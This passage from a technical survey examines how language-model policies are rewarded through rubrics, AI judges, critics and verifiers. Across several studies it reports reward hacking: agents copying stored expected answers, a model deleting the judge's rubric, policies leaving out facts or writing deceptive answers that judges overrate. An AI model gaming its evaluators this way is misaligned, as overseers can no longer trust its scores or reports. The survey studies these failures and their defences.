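where uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts.

Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three attempts without the plan and two of three with it. The uplift is 1/3, and a quality score of 0.9 adds 0.15 to the reward. If the executor instead fails all three attempts with the plan, the same quality score subtracts 0.15. An equally harmful plan with a quality score of 0.2 would subtract only 0.03. The formula therefore penalizes plausible but misleading plans most, but it also means that a harmful plan gets a higher reward if it is written worse.

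The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four coding benchmarks:

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5% |
| Check result only | 52.3% |
| Check result + quality | 51.6% |
| Quality × uplift only | 52.7% |
| Check result + quality × uplift | 54.9% |

Adding the quality score to the check did slightly worse than using the check alone, but the difference is only about nine items out of 1,228, so it is safest to conclude that the score added nothing. Tying the same score to uplift gained about 41 items over the plain sum. The full reward also beat the check alone in all three model families tested, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 on maths. Its plans averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 under the check alone, so the gains didn't come from longer plans.

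But the gain may not come from the quality score. The executor's success rate without a plan is the same for every plan in a group, so plans in the group differ in uplift only through the results of three more attempts with each plan. More attempts give a steadier estimate of which plans work, which could help without any judgment of quality. A run that added only uplift to the check result would settle this, but Han and colleagues don't report one. The gain also depended on the number of attempts. The model solved 53.8% of the problems with one attempt and 53.2% with five.

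The quality term disappears whenever uplift is zero, which includes every problem the executor can't solve with or without help. If the executor always succeeds alone, a plan can't produce positive uplift.

### Letting a program decide single criteria

Rubrics often mix criteria that a program can check with criteria that it can't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a scoring method for each criterion. For a checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer, such as a number, a time or a position in an image, and a program compares it with the target. A judge scores each of the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. In their test data for the scoring model, programs decided 61% of the criteria.

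In the bicarbonate example, the extracting model would copy the dose that the answer recommends for the first four hours, and a program would compare it with 150 mEq. Answer D mentioned 150 only in passing, so it would get credit for the right dose only if the extracting model copied the wrong number.

The extracting model never gets the target, because it might copy the target instead of the value in the answer. Neither it nor the judge gets the image, because a model with the image might work out the right answer and credit the policy with it. The extracting model also isn't allowed to return a verdict such as "true" for the program to confirm, because that would record the model's opinion as a checked fact.

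The reward is then a weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it falls to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. An answer that explained the patient's lab values well but never recommended a dose would receive a reward of zero.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen vision model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. Training on checked final answers raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and the full method reached 77.7 to 78.2. The full method changes several things at once, so these runs can't show how much the program contributed. A separate audit of the scoring system can. Yu and colleagues wrote 250 bad answers of each of several kinds and measured how often the system gave credit that it shouldn't have:

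| Scoring system | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False credit: no final answer | False credit: wrong but plausible | False credit: written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Program, but target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

The program made no difference on ordinary answers but helped on the kinds of answer a policy might drift toward. A developer who tested only on ordinary answers would therefore have seen no reason to use it. Letting the extracting model see the target did at least as much harm as removing the program. This fits Zhou's finding that a judge does better if it commits to its own answer before comparing.

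On answers written to fool the scorer, the full method gave false credit more often on checkable criteria (21.4%) than on judged ones (13.7%). The program compares values exactly, but a language model has to find the value in the answer first, and it may pick out the right number from an answer that mentions it several times without ever settling on it.

The audit involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a policy would have learned to exploit the remaining errors.

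### Keeping the criteria that go with right answers

Outcomes can also determine which criteria belong in the rubric. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria for its own reasoning on maths problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem and then, under a different prompt, writes a list of weighted criteria. A separate frozen model judges which solutions meet each criterion. The method keeps a criterion only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and having the right answer is above 0.2.

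Suppose four of eight solutions to the rectangle problem are correct. The criterion "Checks that the two sides add up to 24" is true of three correct solutions and one wrong one, so its correlation with correctness is 0.5 and it stays in the rubric. "Numbers every step" is true of two correct solutions and two wrong ones, so its correlation is zero and it is removed.

A solution earns +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 for meeting the surviving criteria. A wrong answer therefore gets at most 0, however well it is presented, and a right one gets at least 1. The model also earns a reward based on the share of its proposed criteria that survive, which encourages it to replace criteria that every solution already meets.

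With so few solutions, many useless criteria pass the filter by chance. If half the solutions are right and each has an even chance of meeting an irrelevant criterion, that criterion passes 36% of the time with eight solutions and 23% of the time with sixteen. These errors are random, so they should partly cancel out over many problems, as the random label flips did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

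A criterion is more worrying when it correlates with right answers for a bad reason. Wandering solutions are often wrong, and one of the paper's sample criteria penalizes wandering, but a policy could learn to write short, direct solutions that are no more accurate. Unlike a fixed rubric, the filter has some protection against this, because it recalculates the correlation for every new group and drops the criterion once wrong solutions meet it as often as right ones.

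With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school maths competition, from 34.8% under outcome rewards alone to 37.5%. It also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 46.6% to 48.8%, but lowered it on a set of medical questions from 38.3% to 36.5%. The gains with a 4-billion-parameter model were mostly smaller.

In another run, Sheng and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained only on the criteria. Accuracy still rose steadily, whereas training on random scores brought no improvement and caused some sudden drops. They take this as evidence that the criteria are reliable without outcome rewards, but the filter had used the correct answers to choose those criteria, so outcomes still guided the training. A run without the filter would test whether the criteria stay reliable without outcomes. In the closest run they report, the model was not rewarded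 for writing criteria that passed the filter. The correlation between the criteria and correct answers stayed flat, while the criteria became easier for the policy to satisfy. With that reward, the correlation rose during training and the criteria became harder to satisfy.

If every solution in a group is wrong, no correlation can be calculated and no criterion is kept. The same is true of any task without correct answers, and Sheng and colleagues list the effect on such tasks as unknown.

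### A critic that looks for one fault

A biography may contain thirty facts, and a program may have to handle endless possible inputs. If an answer counts as good only when it meets every requirement, its score is the lowest score on any single one:

reward = minimum over all criteria of (1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if not)

Checking everything takes a lot of work for the biography and is impossible for the program. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a critic to identify one likely fault in the answer, and an outside validator checks only that fault. The critic earns 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the policy earns the opposite. A critic that always found the worst fault would reproduce the formula with one check per answer.

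For biographies, the validator compared the suspicious fact with Wikipedia. The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact reached 87% and took 5.7 times as many checks. Training against an ordinary learned reward model reached 72%.

Tests with a 4-billion-parameter model show what the validator and the critic each contributed:

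| Setup | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, real validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The whole gain vanished when the verdicts were random. This shows that the method needs true verdicts, but random verdicts are an easy baseline to beat. A more direct test of grounding would use the critic's own opinion of whether the fault is real as the verdict, as an ungrounded judge does.

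The policy trained with the frozen critic had the highest share of correct facts, but only because it had learned to include fewer facts. The validator can only test facts that the biography contains, so leaving facts out is a safe way to score well. The trained critic found more of the real errors, and the policy trained with it ended up including more correct facts than it did at the start.

On programming tasks, the critic wrote test cases. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final policies solved 92.1% and 93.3% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a difference of two problems.

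Wu and colleagues expect the method to work for stories too, but they haven't tried it. In the story about the two sisters, a critic might point out that one sister names the buyer before anyone has told her who it is, and a validator could check the text for that. If the critic complained that the dialogue was lifeless, the validator would have no fact in the text to check.

### Calibrating an agent's view of its own steps

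An agent may take twenty steps before it learns whether it has succeeded, and the final result doesn't show which steps helped. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, have the agent look back over the finished trajectory and mark each step +1 if useful and −1 if not. Their main test is a text game in which the agent finds ingredients in a house and cooks a meal. Most steps in the game earn no points, so the marks supply the missing reward.

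To ground the marks, they compare *s*, the share of steps that the agent marks as useful, with *p*, the share of the available points that it earned:

calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2·|*p* − *s*|, 0, 1) − 1

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.1 or less earns the full +1, and a gap of 0.6 or more costs 1. An agent that earns 30% of the points and marks 60% of its steps as useful gets 0.2. This is added to the average of the game's own reward and the step marks.

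The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B in the cooking game:

| Training reward | Validation games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.7% | 17.2% |
| Game only | 27.9% | 24.5% |
| Game + uncalibrated marks | 28.5% | 25.6% |
| Game + calibrated marks | 34.7% | 28.9% |

This comparison isolates the effect of grounding better than most of the others because the two final runs differ only in the calibration reward. The agent's uncalibrated assessment of its own steps added about one point, and the calibration reward added another three to six.

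Much of the trouble came from the model overrating the "inventory" command, which lists what the agent is carrying. The model judged the command useful in 81% of cases. The command made up 8.5% of the agent's actions before training, 24.3% after training with uncalibrated marks, and 14.3% after training with calibrated marks. The uncalibrated agent also marked a larger share of its steps as useful than the calibrated agent did, but completed less of the task. On 764 actions labeled by humans, the calibrated agent's marks matched 72% of the labels, compared with 66% for the uncalibrated agent and 67% for the untrained model.

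The formula only compares the share of steps the agent marks as useful with the share of points it earns. If an agent earns 30% of the points and marks three of its ten steps as useful, it gets the full calibration reward even if it picked the wrong three. An agent can also lose reward for marking its steps correctly. If every step was sensible but the agent ran out of time before most of the points were available, it gets more reward for calling some of those steps useless.

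Calibration helped less on a simulated shopping site, where it raised Llama's validation score from 30.9% to 31.3%. Yao and colleagues suspect this is because shopping takes only about five steps, compared with about nineteen for the other tasks, so there is less to explain with step-by-step marks.

### When the check itself is wrong

All of these methods treat the check as the truth, but a check can be incomplete or faulty. A final-answer check accepts lucky guesses, and the Wikipedia check ignored missing facts. In their coding experiments, Wu and colleagues used training problems from a collection with some noisy and incomplete tests. They blame those tests for the failure of a learned reward model, which lowered one policy's average score across several coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 49.1. But rewarding the same policy directly for passing tests from that collection raised its average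 to 52.3. So the tests were useful despite their faults, and putting a learned reward model between them and the policy seems to have made those faults more harmful.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one AI model rewrites another's instructions and an AI judge helps decide whether the result is better. These systems change prompts, not weights, so the evidence about training is indirect. Wahi's main rule is that a mechanical rejection always overrides the judge's approval. Programs limit the size of each change, check that the output format still works, and undo the change if the agent then passes fewer test cases. In about fifty rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system's rules required an AI reviewer to approve each of those six before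 it took effect.

A rule like this acts as a gate in a reward formula. It differs from the veto in *V-Rubrics*, which an AI judge controls.

The mechanical parts failed too. In one early system, a model deleted the judge's entire rubric, which made the judge's output unreadable, and the scoring program filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything without warning. Because most of the reference scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt as the best. In another case, a data-import bug labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions because following them had counted as a mistake. Some agents also got perfect scores by finding stored copies of the expected answers. Wahi now plants test cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score triggers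 an investigation.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality by comparing its scores with reference scores. Agreement reached 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning but only 51.9% on the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Engineers had scored only the original 15, and an AI model tuned to match them had scored the rest, so part of the drop may be disagreement between two models. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no lasting improvement. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric.

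## Training the judge on tasks with known answers

The methods in the previous section need some checkable outcome for the task the policy is rewarded on. A developer who wants to reward short stories has none, but may have thousands of maths problems with known answers. The developer could train the judge on those problems and then have it score the stories, which is the idea behind Kimi K2's critic updates. Several experiments show that training on known answers can make a judge more accurate on similar tasks. There is much less evidence that it makes the judge better at scoring stories.

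### Rewarding correct verdicts

In the basic procedure, which the reconstruction of K2's critic update also uses, the judge sees answers without their known outcomes and earns a reward when its verdict is right. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge of code this way. The judge reads a programming problem with several candidate programs, reasons about them and picks one. Running the programs on test cases shows whether its choice was correct. The reasoning needs no labels, because training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct choice.

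A developer could instead reward a critic for the effect of its comments. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an actor that answers a maths problem, reads the critic's comments and revises its answer. The actor's weights stay fixed while the critic learns. Whether the revised answer is right is a poor measure of whether the critic judged the original answer correctly. Suppose the actor correctly answers 144 to the rectangle problem and the critic says this is wrong. If the actor repeats 144 anyway, a critic rewarded for right revised answers still gets full reward.

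Xi and colleagues tried three rewards of this kind. Two produced an overly cautious critic, which seldom spoiled right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It produced a critic that corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. With each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

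Their solution was to reward the verdict directly. For 500 steps, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. For another 500 steps, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is right, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from the critic that the first 500 steps produced. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH:

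| Critic | Final answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained on example critiques only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Rewarded only through revisions (best earlier method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Direct verdict reward, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The actor's original answers were wrong 63.1% of the time, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 63.1% of the time. The critic rewarded only through revisions did barely better. The second stage worked fairly well alone because it also includes the verdict reward, which suggests that rewarding verdicts matters more than doing so in a separate stage.

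Learning to judge also seems to have improved the critic's advice. In a test by Xi and colleagues, a program identified the wrong answers, so the critic only had to explain how to fix them. The actor then reached 53.3% with the two-stage critic and 50.2% with the best critic trained only on revisions.

The critic's judgment remained poor on harder questions. In another experiment, Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on 30,000 examples and tested it on science questions and competition maths:

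| Test | Actor's accuracy | Verdicts right before reinforcement learning | Verdicts right after | If the critic rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.3% | 41.2% | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 53.4% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.1% | 93.3% |

On AIME 2025, the critic initially scored the same as if it had accepted every answer. After training, it must still have accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. A policy trained against this critic would have had many false positives to exploit. Xi and colleagues didn't test this, since they used the critic to improve answers, not to reward a policy.

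### A judge calibrated on 1,024 maths answers

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* does train a policy against its judge. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, modified to choose among options, which gives a probability *p* that the final answer is correct. The known answers are used to set only two numbers, *a* and *b*, in

reward = σ(*a* · log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts the result back into a probability. The labels came from 1,024 answers to MATH problems, written by Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku and marked right or wrong. The fit gave *a* = 1.036 and *b* = −0.556, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. Both numbers then stayed fixed throughout training.

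During 100 steps of training on this reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below its true accuracy, and the gap did not grow. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% with rewards from the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. Zhou's policy, by contrast, learned almost nothing from its own verdicts while the gap between its reward and accuracy approached the maximum.

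But the 1,024 labels can't explain most of that difference. Because *a* is positive, calibration never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it couldn't have helped the judge detect an error it had missed. It could only change how far apart the scores were, which affected training because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from a model more than 15 times the size of the policy. A more conventional judge built on the same model and calibrated with the same labels didn't inflate rewards either, and its average reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true value. No run used uncalibrated scores, so the experiment can't show what the labels contributed to the policy.

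The calibration also worked less well when the problems changed. In a run on the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge put the chance of a correct answer at 0.28 on average, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The judge was overconfident from the start but did not become more lenient during the run, accepting a steady 9–10% of wrong answers. The proposed remedy is to recalibrate on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

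### Checking the verifier's own critiques

Checking the final answer is not enough to judge a proof, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through false steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final-answer rewards often accept proofs with obvious flaws. So even within maths, training a model to get answers right doesn't automatically make it a good judge of reasoning.

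They therefore trained a verifier on human grades. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of contest problems as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score *s*′. If the expert's score is *s*, the reward is

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This is grounding in a looser sense than in Kimi K2's maths tasks, because no program establishes the truth.

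If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's critiques too, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the same ratings were part of the reward, the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

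The verifier then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. At first, this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues made it grade its own work as part of the task, with

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-critique

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it grades the proof 0 and gives a sound explanation, but no reward if it claims the proof is perfect.

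As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. This resembles Kimi K2's loop, in which the critic keeps learning from the current policy's answers. Experts labelled the early proofs, but the models did all the labelling in the last two rounds. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked any flaw they reported. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed critiques gave it that score, and full marks if no critique found a valid flaw. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' but give no figure. If the verifier and meta-verifier share an error, it could enter the training data through these labels.

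The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to human graders. It searched through dozens of candidate proofs, with 64 critiques of each. The evaluation included no comparison with a verifier that was never retrained, so the results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

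### DeepSeek-V4's reward model

DeepSeek also used its V3 model's votes as feedback on the model's own answers to open-ended questions, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). RewardBench tests how well a judge picks the better of two answers. Taking six votes instead of one raised the model's RewardBench score on reasoning from 84.3% to 89.2% but left its score on ordinary chat at 96.9%.

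DeepSeek also trains the judging for its successor. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy acts as its own generative reward model and evaluates trajectories using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

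The description doesn't explain how DeepSeek decides which of the model's judgments to reward. DeepSeek presumably uses the human annotations and may also use checkable outcomes. It gives no accuracy figures for the judge and doesn't compare it with a fixed judge. Shan and Shao warn that updating criteria and policy together can create feedback loops, and a policy that shares its weights with its judge seems open to the same risk. DeepSeek-V4 is therefore evidence that a major lab relies on a trained self-judge, but not that known answers keep such a judge accurate.

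### Does the skill carry over?

Training on tasks with known answers might transfer to open-ended tasks because much of judging either kind is careful reading. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 36% of the false credits in their rubric training went to answers that met only part of a criterion. A judge trained to reject almost-correct derivations might give such credit less often and be less influenced by confident wording.

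Some skills do carry over between checkable tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* took the two numbers fitted on maths and applied them to four other kinds of question. The table shows the average calibration error, where lower is better:

| Test | Decision judge, raw | Decision judge, maths fit | Conventional judge, raw | Conventional judge, maths fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
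| IFEval (instructions) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The maths labels improved one judge's results on all four tests and worsened the other's on all four, although both judges used the same underlying model. A developer can't assume that calibrating a judge on maths will help, or even be harmless, on other tasks.

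The argument against transfer is that correctness is not taste. The best evidence on this comes from *J1* (2025), which trained judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of better and worse answers, covering both checkable and open-ended prompts. The judges were then tested on two sets of pairs. In one, people had voted for the answer they preferred, and in the other, one answer was objectively correct:

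| Judge | Agreement with human preference | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after J1 training | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 57.6% |

The smaller judge gained about four points on both correctness and preference, while the larger one gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on preference. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also helped much more with correctness than with preference. GPT-4o predicted preferences better than any of the Llama judges but was much worse than the 70B ones at recognizing correct answers. Evidently, a judge can be good at one of these tasks without being equally good at the other. However, human votes are noisy, and even the full DeepSeek-R1 agreed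 with only 68.0% of them, so strong judges may have little room to improve on the preference test. The training data also included open-ended pairs, which may account for all of the smaller judge's gain on preference.

Other comparisons also show that skill at judging maths doesn't guarantee skill elsewhere. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two versions of a judge called RM-R1, one that started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one that started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can ignore style, the distilled version's stronger reasoning helped on maths, where it scored 83.9% against the other's 67.0%, but not on chat, where it scored 64.0% against 66.6%. *SLMJury* (2026) found that judges from the Qwen 2.5 family exceeded 90% on maths but fell below 65% on general reasoning,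 while the Phi-4 and Qwen 3 judges were about equally good at both.

A judge trained on preferences can also score higher on some benchmarks than one that is better at recognizing correct answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs was more accurate than the decision judge on RM-Bench (95.1% to 89.1%) and RewardBench 2 (89.4% to 85.2%), but less accurate on JudgeBench (74.4% to 78.0%), where one answer is objectively right. Training a judge on preferences seems to do little harm to its ability to recognize correct answers. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), judges trained to predict how people's preferences divide remained competitive on JudgeBench.

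Part of taste may be impossible to write down as criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured how well checkable facts and written criteria together predict which answers people prefer on maths and programming questions. The predictions left a gap, and combining seven judges improved them by only about half a point on a 100-point scale, roughly a tenth of that gap. Taste probably matters more in fiction than in answers about programming, so the gap may be larger for the story about the two sisters, and training the judge on maths is unlikely to close it.

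### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Grading the judge's answer as right or wrong gives it very little information about its reasoning. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy is unlikely to solve a maths problem by luck, while a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. Training then reinforces the worthless critique that came with the lucky guess. Pure guesses should do little lasting harm, because training penalizes them as often as it rewards them. A shortcut that is right more often than not, such as the preference for tidy answers that K2's critic might learn, is more dangerous because training reinforces it.

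Chen and colleagues measured this effect in judges that write a rubric, compare two answers on each criterion and then choose a winner. Each label only identified the preferred answer, so it supplied a single bit of information, as a checked outcome does. The experimenters compared the judges' work with evaluations derived from human feedback:

| Training | Correct winner | Correct verdicts on single criteria |
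|---|---|---|
| Example evaluations only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for the correct winner | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Also rewarded for supported criterion verdicts and guided by reference rubrics | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the outcome made the judge better at choosing winners but worse at explaining why they won. During training, its verdicts on individual criteria increasingly just supported the winner it had chosen. Rubric rewards often add up such verdicts, so a developer who tracked only the share of correct winners would have thought the judge was improving while the numbers that go into the rubric score got worse.

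To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used a separate frozen model that is shown one criterion at a time, but not which answer the judge preferred. The judge earns a reward for each criterion on which it agrees with that model. Li and colleagues instead used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. Their judge earns extra reward for covering the points that a good critique should make, but only if it also picks the right winner. Known answers alone supervise only the judge's verdicts, while both of these methods, like the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also supervise its reasons.

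Policies can still learn to exploit a judge that reasons before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges on open-ended tasks scored well even with a stronger judge that did not supply their rewards, partly by writing deceptive answers that the stronger judge overrated too.

### No controlled test of transfer

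No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same policy twice on open-ended tasks, once with a judge that is updated on checkable outcomes and once with a judge that is not updated. The main claim behind Kimi K2's critic updates therefore remains publicly untested.

In *URPO*, the closest published run, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of task at once: problems with checkable answers, rankings of other models' answers, and open-ended prompts for which the model scored its own answers. For the ranking tasks, the reward was the share of answer pairs the model put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. If the model ranks four answers and gets five of the six pairs right, it earns (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

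The combined model beat one trained with a separate, frozen judge, scoring 44.8 versus 42.2 on AlpacaEval and, as a judge, 85.2 versus 83.6 on RewardBench. But the two setups differed in whether the judge shared the policy's weights, whether it kept learning and what else it learned, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checkable problems. In addition, the model practiced judging on preference data and used the checkable problems to practice answering. Lu and colleagues consider outside preference data essential, because a model without it might exploit weaknesses in its own judging. Moonshot expects checkable outcomes to provide similar protection for K2.

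Xi and colleagues also tested their critic on an open-ended task, summarizing news articles. The average gap between the critic's score and the reference score fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries improved. But the reference scores came from a learned reward model, and the critic had trained on that model's scores for other summaries. The result shows that a critic can learn to imitate another model's scoring, and it doesn't involve transfer from maths.

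Training a policy on both checkable and open-ended tasks seems to work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that replacing half of the maths prompts with chat prompts, and scoring everything with one reward model, kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. This supports mixing tasks when training a policy, but the judge in those runs was never trained on the maths problems' outcomes.

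Testing whether K2's method works would require a frozen critic, an updated one, and a third trained on the same answers as the updated one but with outcomes assigned at random. Comparing only the first two would not rule out that a benefit from the updates came merely from exposure to the policy's latest writing.
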